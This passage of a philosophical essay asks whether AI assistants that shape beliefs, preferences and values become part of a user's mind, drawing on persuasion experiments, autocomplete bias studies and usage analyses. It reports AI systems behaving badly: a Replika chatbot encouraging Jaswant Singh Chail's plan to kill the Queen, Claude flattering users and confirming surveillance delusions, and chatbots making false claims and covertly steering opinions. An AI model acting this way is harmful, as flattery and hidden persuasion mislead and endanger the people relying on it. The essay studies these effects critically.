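Part of the argument is about what explains Twin Otto's actions. He has written "51st Street" in his notebook, but if he misreads it as "53rd", he will walk to 53rd Street, just as Otto does. The entry affects what he does only through what he comes to think when he reads it.

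Gertler's other main example is closer to an AI that shapes beliefs. An evil demon causes Elsa to have whatever occurrent beliefs it likes. The demon is always there, its messages need no decoding, and Elsa can't help accepting them. She even consented, because she once mistook the demon for a virtuous creature and let it decide what she should believe. The demon therefore meets all the conditions that Clark and Chalmers discussed, including past endorsement. Yet if Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the answer is surely yes.

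A defender could say that being unable to refuse a belief is different from trusting its source the way Otto trusts his notebook. That seems right, and it would mean that Elsa's mind is not extended. But Ruth's mind would still count as extended if she told her assistant to keep her opinions up to date as it saw fit, and could end the arrangement at any time but never did.

Gertler's own solution, that only occurrent states are strictly mental, has a serious drawback. Most of what we call a person's values influence her while she is thinking of something else. On this view, Ruth's conviction that nobody should have to leave their district for lack of money is not strictly part of her mind on any day when it doesn't occur to her.

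### What belief offloading is

Cognitive offloading is using the body or an outside resource to reduce mental work, such as by keeping passwords in a file. Guingrich and colleagues define belief offloading as a special case, in which a person uses something outside herself, intentionally or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. They think this matters more than offloading a phone number, because people act on their beliefs and are answerable for them.

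They set three conditions for an interaction with an AI system to count:

- **Uptake.** The person comes to believe something because of how the system framed, combined or recommended it. Looking up something she already believed is not enough.
- **Formation.** She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration.** Her later thinking and behaviour stay in line with what the system first told her.

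In one of their examples, a man asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with his partner. Getting help with the wording is ordinary cognitive offloading. But the chatbot also sympathises with him and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. He starts an argument on the assumption that his partner doesn't respect him, keeps making decisions about the relationship on that basis, and in time adopts other beliefs about his partner that fit the assumption.

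The short version of the uptake condition requires that the system's output play "a constitutive role in belief formation". The full definition requires only that the output be "a non-trivial causal factor" in the person's adopting the belief. These are different requirements, and Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of moving from one to the other without an argument. The chatbot's remark about the partner caused the man's belief, but nothing in the example suggests that the remark or the chatbot is now part of that belief.

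The phrase can be read more charitably, since it concerns the *formation* of the belief, and the chatbot's reply may well be part of the conversation in which the man formed it. But the paper also appeals to Clark and Chalmers and says that the belief itself is extended in such cases, which its conditions don't support. They include beliefs that have ended up entirely in someone's head, since the paper describes the man as holding the belief "independently" by the third stage. They also exclude the best-known candidate for an extended belief, Otto's, because he only retrieves information from his notebook and the uptake condition leaves out mere retrieval.

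The paper comes closer to describing an extended belief when it separates offloading from delegation. Someone delegates when she asks a system to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then makes up her own mind. She offloads when part of the believing moves to the system, for example when she keeps a belief only because the system keeps affirming it. If Ruth checked with the assistant every evening whether she was still against rent caps, and would have dropped the opinion the first time it disagreed, the assistant would be doing a job that her own judgment normally does. This describes what "constitutive" might mean here better than the three conditions do. An embedded theorist could still say that she has formed the same belief afresh each evening on the assistant's word.

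Belief offloading is still a useful idea because researchers can test its causal condition. They can find out whether people who heard a claim from an AI system come to believe it and act on it.

### Predicting a preference, choosing for someone, and ranking for her

Suppose Ruth's city asks residents to rank twelve proposals for spending a local budget. Her assistant could be involved in several ways.

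The AI might only predict that she will put home insulation first. If she puts the playground first, the prediction was wrong, not her preference. However accurate such predictions become, they are about her preference rather than part of it, as a diagnosis is about a disease.

Or the assistant might fill in Ruth's voting form and submit it while she is at work. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe a man called Theodore who wants to invest for retirement without learning how. He hands most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, who might be a person or a machine. Erler and Müller see nothing to criticise in this. When the adviser buys one bond rather than another, the choice commits Theodore's money, but he may have no preference between them. He wants a comfortable old age without having to read about bonds. Likewise, the form the assistant submits counts as Ruth's vote whether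 or not she has a preference about anything on it.

In the interesting case, Ruth reads the assistant's ranking and takes it as her own. She argues for insulation at a residents' meeting and is disappointed when it loses. She can't remember the order of all twelve items, so when someone asks whether she would rather have the cycle lane or the new benches, she looks at the list and picks the one ranked higher.

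The closest case in the original paper is Clark and Chalmers's waiter, but he keeps track of tastes the customer already had. Ruth's assistant ranked proposals she had never compared. The ranking was not her preference before she read it, for the same reason that the assistant's verdict on older buildings was not her belief before she asked for it. Once she has accepted the list, it is available to her, she trusts it, and it guides what she says and does. If the address in Otto's notebook is one of his beliefs, it is hard to see why her list could not hold one of her preferences.

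One difference seems to weaken the case without destroying it. Suppose Ruth walks past the site of the cycle lane and then the square where the benches would go, and finds that she cares much more about the benches, but her list ranks the cycle lane higher. Most people would say that the list was out of date, or had never been right about her, and would go by what she now wants. This suggests that the list was a record of her preference and could be wrong about it. A defender can reply that her preference was in the list until the walk changed her mind, as Otto's belief might be in his notebook until he found a street sign that didn't match it.

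But on either account the list supplies only a ranking. It doesn't record that she wants any of these things enough to give up an evening for a residents' meeting, and writing that down wouldn't make it true of her. So if a preference can lie partly in an AI, the AI holds the ranking while the wanting stays with the person.

### Theodore's moral adviser

The requirements for a value are stricter still, because a person uses it to judge what she wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this kind of judgment central to being a person. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, and who sides with the second desire. Ruth similarly sides with her standard about people and their districts when it conflicts with her liking for a candidate.

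An AI might take over some of this work. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for a moral adviser, a system that would work out what a user's stated values imply, using far more information than she could handle. They then imagine that Theodore has one. It is always on his phone, he consults it regularly, and he accepts its advice without hesitation.

They worry about someone who relied on such a device for all weighty moral choices and could justify them only by repeating the device's explanation. They say this person would arguably have failed to develop an important part of himself, unlike someone who hadn't bothered to learn about bonds.

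Erler and Müller then consider a defence of Theodore. His adviser meets Clark's conditions, so if the extended mind thesis is true, the adviser's moral reasoning is Theodore's own, and he has not failed to do any. They point out that this defence relies on a controversial thesis. It also seems to fail even if the thesis is true. Suppose a neighbour asks Theodore why he refused to sign a petition. He can read out the adviser's explanation, but if she finds a fault in it, he has to ask the adviser what to say next. Even if the adviser is part of him, she still can't get a reason from him that he understands.

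Theodore may still hold a value even if only the adviser can give the reasons for it. Many honest people would struggle to explain what is wrong with lying, and many religious believers live by rules that they leave to scholars to justify. We still say that these people have values, because they feel ashamed when they break the rules and will put up with a lot to keep them.

Which values Theodore holds depends on how he would react if his AI adviser changed. Suppose it has told him that he owes as much to people who will be born in a century as to his neighbours, and he has accepted this. An update then makes the adviser favour the neighbours. If Theodore is troubled and feels that he would be letting someone down by going along with it, the earlier value is in him, even though he can't defend it. If he switches without noticing any loss, he never judged anything by that value. His standard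 all along was that one should do as the adviser says. That is also a value, though a thin one, and he holds it without the adviser's help.

Either way, it is hard to find a value of Theodore's that lies in the device. The device may contain much that he needs to apply his values, such as facts about the petition and inferences he could not make. Someone convinced by Otto's story could count this material as part of Theodore's moral thinking. But Theodore has to endorse a standard himself. If he asks the device whether he would approve of a standard on reflection, he still has to accept or reject the answer.

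Guingrich and colleagues leave open whether people can offload moral commitments at all, or whether the idea is incoherent. The case of Theodore suggests that people can offload to an AI most of the work of forming a moral commitment and saying what follows from it, but that they can't offload holding it.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed an adviser that would avoid the problem by questioning the user, as Socrates did, until she worked out a better opinion for herself. Erler and Müller prefer this to ready-made advice. If it worked, she would end up with a value she could explain to her neighbour. This adviser might have changed her more deeply than Theodore's changed him, but there would be even less reason to call the adviser part of her.

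### Spring and June

The difference between an attitude's cause and its realiser gives us an argument about any value that an AI gave someone and that she now holds without help. Suppose that Ruth's standard about people and their districts came from her conversations with the assistant. The argument has four steps:

1. Shaping takes time. Between January and May, the conversations gradually changed what Ruth values.
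2. To be part of a value at a given time, a thing must at that time be doing some of the work that makes it her value.
3. In June Ruth judges candidates by this standard with her phone switched off. The assistant is doing none of the work.
4. So in June the assistant is not part of the value, though it helped to cause it.

Perhaps surprisingly, Clark and Chalmers provide support for the second step. They contrast their view with an older one, from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, that the meaning of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. When people there think about "water", they are thinking about XYZ, even if their brains are just like ours. But someone from Earth who found herself surrounded by XYZ would still be thinking about ordinary water, because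 of her history.

Clark and Chalmers call outside factors passive when they are "distal and historical" and don't drive anyone's thinking now. They insist that Otto's notebook is active now. An AI that shaped a value months ago and plays no further role is passive in this sense, so their argument for the notebook doesn't extend to it.

The older view does suggest an objection. Philosophers who hold it will often say that the water partly *constitutes* what the thought is about, and an AI could play the same role. Cappelen and Dever argue that artificial experts might one day settle what people's words mean, as medical experts settle what counts as arthritis. If Ruth learned the word "affordable" from the assistant and means by it whatever the assistant means, then the assistant helps determine what her value is about, even when her phone is off.

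This is an exception to a careless version of the second step, which properly concerns only what realises a mental state. It doesn't show that the assistant is thinking with her. The water in a lake may determine what someone's thought is about without being part of that person's mind.

Cappelen and Dever also consider the stronger possibility that, if an AI can have concepts and be part of someone's mind, that person might acquire concepts from it that she could never have grasped alone. Both conditions are contested, and the second is the question at issue in Ruth's case.

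The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff replies more directly, denying that constitution has to hold at a single moment. The usual picture comes from examples like a statue and its clay, which are both present at once. But thinking is a process, and the parts of a process are spread out over time. A symphony's first movement is part of the symphony even though it ends before the second begins. Perhaps the conversations in spring are part of Ruth's valuing in a similar way.

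Kirchhoff is right about processes, and the evening exchange on 3 March may be part of the process of making up her mind that ran from January to May. But the value she has in June is the product of that process, and the exchange is not part of the value, just as kneading is part of baking a loaf but not part of the loaf. To count the conversations as part of the value, we would have to think of the value as a process too, one that began in January and has not ended.

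Something can sustain a value for years without being part of it. Suppose Ruth's conviction weakens whenever she goes a fortnight without talking about it, and the assistant revives it each time. The shaping never finishes, but two days after she last opened the app, Ruth still judges by her standard, and whatever enables her to do so then is in her. Similarly, an athlete who would lose her fitness without her trainer has that fitness in her own heart and muscles. The argument is inconclusive only if Ruth can't use the standard at all without consulting the assistant, and in that case, as with Theodore, it becomes doubtful that the standard is hers.

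### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

Some people's beliefs develop day by day in conversation with a chatbot, with no clear line between shaping a belief and holding it. Osler argues that such beliefs can be *distributed delusions*, which span the person and the AI. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen.

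As Osler recounts the case, Chail believed he was a Sith assassin from the *Star Wars* films and wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre by British troops at Jallianwala Bagh. For weeks he had discussed this with Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika. Sarai replied that it was impressed, called his plan wise and assured him he was well trained. When he considered acting earlier, it told him the plan was still viable. After his arrest, clinicians judged that he had psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

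The delusion was Chail's own, unlike the invented museum that misled LLM-Otto. In Osler's account, Chail used Sarai to develop his plans, as he might once have used a journal, but Sarai was also a companion that seemed to share his view of the world. It took what he told it as the starting point for everything it said, whereas a friend would probably have looked worried or asked questions.

She also offers what she calls a speculative explanation of why he acted. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people with delusions often don't act on them. Eugen Bleuler remarked that none of the patients who thought they were generals had tried to behave like one. Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement may have made Chail's belief seem part of a shared reality, which helped lead him to act on it.

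Someone who holds the embedded view can accept this whole story and say that Sarai's replies sustained Chail's delusion and made it more detailed, but the delusion itself was in his head. If he could cross the castle grounds and explain himself to the officer without looking at his phone, the argument from June applies to him as it does to Ruth. If the chatbot was ever part of his thinking, it was in the preceding weeks, when he alternated between adding to the plan and seeking reassurance. The argument applies less easily to that period.

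But the two roles Osler describes are in tension. Chail could take comfort from Sarai's agreement only because it seemed to come from someone else. People don't feel that a belief has been confirmed just because they remember it. The more the chatbot's influence depended on seeming to be another person, the less the chatbot resembled Otto's notebook, which Otto hardly notices.

Osler has an answer to this because she thinks other people can also share in a person's thinking. She cites long-married couples who piece together a memory that neither has alone, each adding details and confirming the other's, so that the remembering belongs to the couple. If Chail's case is similar, the process belonged to Chail and Sarai together, which does not by itself make Sarai part of *his* mind. The comparison is also imperfect because both spouses remember the event they are discussing, whereas only Chail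 was deluded.

Osler doesn't need that further step. She treats integration as a matter of degree, so she can say that Chail was closely integrated with Sarai without saying where his mind ended. She also says that readers who reject distributed cognition altogether should still worry about what these systems do to people's grasp of reality. She is right. She thinks Chail's case is so serious because a private belief gained an apparent witness, and that is easier to understand if the witness was not part of him.

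## How far does AI change beliefs and values, and create dependence?

Nobody can say what Jaswant Singh Chail would have done if he had never talked to Sarai. Researchers can answer that kind of question for groups by randomly assigning some people to talk to an AI system and comparing them with people who didn't. Several teams have done this with political opinions. Researchers know much less about values, and most of the evidence about dependence comes from questionnaires, transcripts and a disputed study of doctors.

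Two kinds of result would matter for Ruth. If an AI system changes her opinion, and months later she still holds the new one without consulting the system, then by the argument from June the system is a cause of her opinion, not a part of it. If she does worse when someone takes the assistant away, then she depended on it. Defenders of the extended mind would say that she had lost part of her mind, and defenders of the embedded view that she had lost a prop, but both would have predicted that she would do worse.

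### World champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a chatbot or a person, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

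The chatbots beat every group of human persuaders, including the elite debaters and the canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The table gives the average change in agreement, compared with people who had the neutral chat.

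| Persuader | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, and they could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

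The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Debaters averaged 54 words a message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the chatbots produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed more opinions.

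Surprisingly, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants whose partner made many false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied or made things up.

The participants had chosen to take part in paid online studies, and they didn't know the human persuaders. The researchers acknowledge that a persuader people already know and trust might do better against an AI, so we can't conclude that Ruth's assistant would persuade her more than her uncle would. But the participants didn't know the chatbots either, and so hadn't developed the trust that someone might develop in an assistant over months of evening conversations.

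### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In an earlier and much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and again measured participants' agreement with a statement before and after.

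OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more when people talked with it than when they read a 200-word message it had written. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The difference came from their post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text.

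The researchers also told the models to use different strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence produced an average change of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Their claims were also less accurate under the facts-and-evidence instruction. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not increase persuasion, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a reason the claims persuaded people.

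Giving the models information about the person they were talking to added less than half a point on average, and never more than one. The chatbots changed people's minds while knowing almost nothing about them, which counts against the view that an AI's influence comes from a close fit with its user. Clark suggested that an outside resource should be tailored to the person, and Zhao requires that an AI learn how its user decides. A system can therefore strongly influence someone without meeting these conditions for being part of her mind.

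However, these experiments used little personal information: the participant's starting opinion, her reasons for it and, in some versions, facts such as her age and party. Ruth's assistant has months of her conversations, which may show which arguments she has rejected and which people she admires. We can't tell from the experiments how much difference that extra information would make.

### What is left after ten months

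Most persuasion experiments don't follow up with participants after the session. In the 2025 project, the researchers questioned some participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had faced debaters, canvassers and chatbots. Of these, 2,782 rated the policies again, five to ten months after they first took part.

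Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. However, people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return for it as people who had talked to a human.

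So about a seventh of the AI's effect survived. Politeness towards the researchers is unlikely to explain this, because it would have worn off long before. The participants also could not have been relying on the chatbot's messages when they answered, the way Otto relies on his notebook, so whatever effect remained was in the participants themselves.

An average change of 1.9 points could mean that almost everyone changed very slightly, or that one person in twenty moved by 38 points and everyone else went back to their old opinion. The two possibilities might have much the same effect on politics as a whole, but the conversation mattered a great deal for anyone who moved by 38 points.

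Unlike these participants, Ruth has the conversation again the next evening, and the experiments don't show what happens then. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or the effect might fade each time and return when she next opens the app. In the second case, her opinion could look steady to a friend for as long as she kept using the assistant, then drift back within months of her stopping. A single follow-up survey of regular users could not distinguish these two patterns, so researchers would need to persuade some users to stop.

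### Sentences that a program begins

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo thought that software that completes a person's phrases was a better candidate for taking part in her thinking than a chatbot that sends whole messages. Early experiments suggested that biased software of this kind could affect what people wrote in film or restaurant reviews. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a biased writing assistant could also change people's opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to argue that social media is either good or bad.

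People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. They wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestion, so accepting its sentences to save time doesn't fully explain the difference. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, which psychologists usually consider small.

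Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when it favored their side, compared with 30% when it favored the other side.

At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought about social media before the study. Even these answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on which assistant people had used. Some participants apparently misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one. Ruth could make the same mistake about what she thought in March, and with an assistant that rewrites its summaries, she would have nothing to check her memory against.

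This experiment used one topic, chosen because few people have entrenched views on it, and measured opinions only minutes after the writing. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, with 2,582 participants. In one, people wrote about standardised tests in schools while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's suggested position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments in a list before writing had a weaker effect.

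The other experiment dealt with more contentious topics, including the death penalty and fracking. This time the researchers had recorded each participant's opinion weeks earlier, so they didn't need to rely on anyone's memory. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning some participants beforehand that the suggestions would be biased made no difference, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards. Like Jakesch and colleagues, the researchers measured only short-term effects.

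About 30% of participants in the experiment on school tests accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. Because these participants didn't automatically endorse the suggestions, the suggestions were not part of their minds under Clark's conditions of trust and glue, even though they influenced what the participants thought.

The researchers don't know why it happens. People may infer what they think from what they find themselves writing, or adjust their opinions to fit it, or the suggestions may simply bring one side's arguments to mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests another possibility, from a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so the result could favour its side even though the writers made every decision themselves. The study did not test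 whether this selection changes opinions, but it would help explain why people feel they have merely said what they meant.

This feeling of authorship was one mark of midtended cognition. The experiments suggest that people can have it whether or not the system helped form their view. Participants answered the survey questions with no suggestions on the screen, so the opinion they gave had already become theirs.

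### Has anyone measured a value?

The results so far measure how much people agree with a statement. Suppose a chatbot in one of these studies raised Ruth's support for a rent cap from 30 to 45 by telling her about a city where building had continued under one. She might still believe that nobody should have to leave their district for lack of money, and have changed her mind only about which policy serves that end. Her rating of the policy wouldn't show whether this had happened or whether the standard by which she judges it had changed.

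The chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied facts, which makes a change in factual belief more likely. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of moral concerns the listener already has, and deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens. Both worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. This doesn't show that AI can't change values, because these techniques were also meant to change opinions about policies. But it doesn't support the idea that the opinions changed because the values did.

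One of the 2026 experiments came closer, because participants had money to lose. They talked about the charity Save the Children with either the model Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the comparison group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

If the AI had made people care more about children they would never meet, some of that concern should have lasted. But when the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect of the AI or of the canvassers. The AI had mostly explained what a donation achieves, so people may have acted on that information and then forgotten it. A pound is also a very small sacrifice. Still, this is the closest these experiments come to testing whether an AI left someone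 with a new value, and the researchers found no sign of one.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Landes, Francis and Everett as evidence that AI can change a person's moral stance. Its title says that people defer to AI moral advice, "but not blindly". But a person's moral stance can change without their values changing. If Theodore's adviser tells him he should not sign a petition, he might accept its verdict because of something it told him about the petition, or because he thinks the adviser is usually right. He could do either without changing what he cares about.

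*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports an experiment in which a flattering chatbot made people surer of their guesses about a rule. The experiment measured only belief. If such a chatbot affected values, we would expect it mainly to strengthen those the user already had, since it agrees with her. A researcher who checked only whether people had switched to different values would miss this. To detect it, she would have to find out how much people were now willing to give up for a value, or how they treated those who rejected it.

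People also defer to AI on matters where they have no convictions. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more happy or more sad overall. They then saw an AI's answer, without knowing that the AI was biased, and could change their own. They did so in about 33% of cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never where it matched. People have little at stake in such a judgment, so we can't infer that they would change their moral convictions as often.

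To show that an AI had changed someone's values, researchers would have to test whether she applied the new standard to cases the AI never mentioned, and whether she kept to it when it counted against something she wanted. They would have to run both tests some time after she last talked to the AI. Her opinion about one policy, measured on the same day as the conversation, would be much weaker evidence.

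### Users who hand over moral judgments

Real conversations might contain signs of changed values that a short experiment can't produce. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read and classify the conversations.

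They wanted to know how often a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. They call this *situational disempowerment*. By values they mean guiding principles that shape a person's judgments across many situations, which is close to the sense we have been using. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest she knows is ecologically important. During a conversation with an AI, she comes under pressure, without realizing it, to adopt the view that economic needs should come first.

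A transcript rarely shows what a person's values were beforehand, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the *potential* for such harm. For value judgments, a moderate case was a user who regularly asked the AI to decide what was right, for instance by asking whether she was a good person. A severe case was a user who said she trusted only the AI's ethical guidance.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases involving value judgments and actions were rarer, but each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate cases were much more frequent in some areas of life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds.

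The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened. They found it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages Claude had written for them and came back to say the words had not really been theirs. The researchers found no cases for value judgments.

This is weak evidence that no one's values changed. The researchers looked for signs such as regret and resentment, but a user who regrets a message still has the values by which she condemns it. If a conversation had changed her values, she would judge it by the new ones and might see nothing to regret. The woman in the forest example would probably report that the AI had helped her think clearly. The researchers also warn that harm may have occurred without leaving a trace in a conversation.

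The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. Claude rated conversations on a four-level scale, from none to severe, and its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. A conversation that a person rated moderate and Claude rated severe would therefore count as agreement. Since the main findings concern severe cases, a disagreement of one level could matter a good deal.

Flattery was prominent in this study too. When Claude risked giving users a distorted picture of the world, it most often did so by enthusiastically agreeing with what they already believed, and less often by inventing something. For example, some users thought government agencies were following them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Their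 share of the rated conversations also grew between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in which users leave ratings could explain that.

We can't tell from these transcripts what the AI caused. People who already believe in a conspiracy may seek out long conversations about it, and they may like an AI that agrees with them. We would need to know what would have happened to the same people without Claude, which the experiments on political opinions could show.

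### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Sharma and colleagues also recorded signs that users depended on Claude. In more than one in 10,000 conversations the signs were severe, with the user saying, in effect, that she could not get through the day without it. Conversations with stronger signs of dependence were more likely to show the other problems too. But people often say they couldn't live without something, such as coffee, and a single transcript can't show whether that is true.

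In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, asking them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers come from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to type to the chatbot, talk to it with a neutral voice, or talk to it with an emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

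Participants answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, compulsive use of the chatbot and emotional dependence on it. Emotional dependence covered how distressed they felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people felt little or none.

By the end, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more emotionally dependent on it, lonelier, and saw less of other people. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to spend beyond the required five minutes. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot for longer because of their loneliness, or something else during the month may have affected both their loneliness and the time they spent with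 it.

The comparisons between kinds of chatbot are more reliable, because participants were assigned to them at random. For a given amount of daily use, people who talked aloud reported less emotional dependence than people who typed. This result still needs some caution. People with a voice chatbot used it for around six minutes a day, compared with just over four for typing, so comparing people who spent equal time no longer compares exactly the randomly assigned groups. And because everyone in the study used a chatbot, we can't tell whether using one made people more or less lonely.

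The questionnaire also measured only part of what dependence means here. Someone depends on a system if she does worse, or can't decide, when she loses it. Fang and colleagues asked people how they felt about being without the chatbot, but did not take it away and see how they managed. Ruth might feel no distress on an evening without her phone and still be unable to say what she thinks about the older buildings, while someone else might miss her chatbot badly but make decisions well without it.

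The participants used GPT-4o, and many users protested when it was retired in 2026. Low average scores in a month-long study are compatible with those protests, since a small share of a very large number of users is still many people. The study's usage data are consistent with this, as most participants spent only a few minutes a day with the chatbot but a few spent up to nearly half an hour.

The retirement of GPT-4o took one particular model away from more users than any experimenter could have arranged, while other models stayed available. Zhao's test is whether a user does worse without her particular AI than with an equivalent tool. The users who protested evidently did not regard the newer models as equivalent. But to apply the test, someone would have had to measure how these users thought and decided before and after the retirement. The protests show that people were attached to the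 model, but not what they could no longer do without it.

### Doctors without their AI

To see whether people lose an ability by using AI, researchers have to compare how well people perform without it before and after a period of use. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 study that did this in several hospitals, with experienced doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the hospitals introduced an AI that points out suspicious spots, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. After they had become used to the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

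That would be a loss of about a fifth, which would matter to patients. But other doctors have disputed the finding. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. The study included only nineteen doctors and did not report how long they spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is surprising if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial of the same type of AI found that it didn't improve detection, so it is not clear what the doctors would have come to depend on.

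If the loss was real, it would be a different kind of loss from Otto's when someone takes his notebook. Otto would be back where he was before he had the notebook, but the doctors would have been worse off than before they used the AI. The extended and embedded views both predict that a person will do worse without a resource she relies on. To explain why she falls below her earlier level, we also have to suppose that using the AI changed something in her. An opinion that outlasts the conversation is also a change in her, and neither change shows whether the AI was part of her thinking while she was using it.

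Studies of writing are closer to Ruth's case, but the best-known one is weak. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no help. In the first session, 83% of those who used the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most, since it was small and critics have published a list of problems with its analysis.

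If the finding holds up, it fits fairly well with the experiments on biased writing assistants. A person may keep an opinion she wrote down with an AI's help but forget the words and reasons that went with it. In June, for example, Ruth remembers that she opposed the cap, but not much else.

Earlier technologies give some reason to doubt that the losses will be large. Reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Across 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, those who used more digital technology were less likely to suffer cognitive decline, although cognitive decline may also cause people to stop using technology. Margondai and colleagues note that calculators took over arithmetic but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas a language model can do the composing too. They consider it an open question whether this difference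 matters.

Aviation may be the better guide. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills, but they get worse at understanding what is going on, working out what is wrong and deciding what to do next. If the same happened to Ruth, she could still argue fluently for opinions she already had, but would be worse at forming one about a new proposal. Researchers could test for this by asking people like her to assess unfamiliar proposals without an assistant, once before they start using one and again a year later.

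## When does AI influence become manipulation?

The persuasion experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether the chatbots had treated them fairly. A chatbot that changed someone's mind with good arguments could score the same as one that used flattery.

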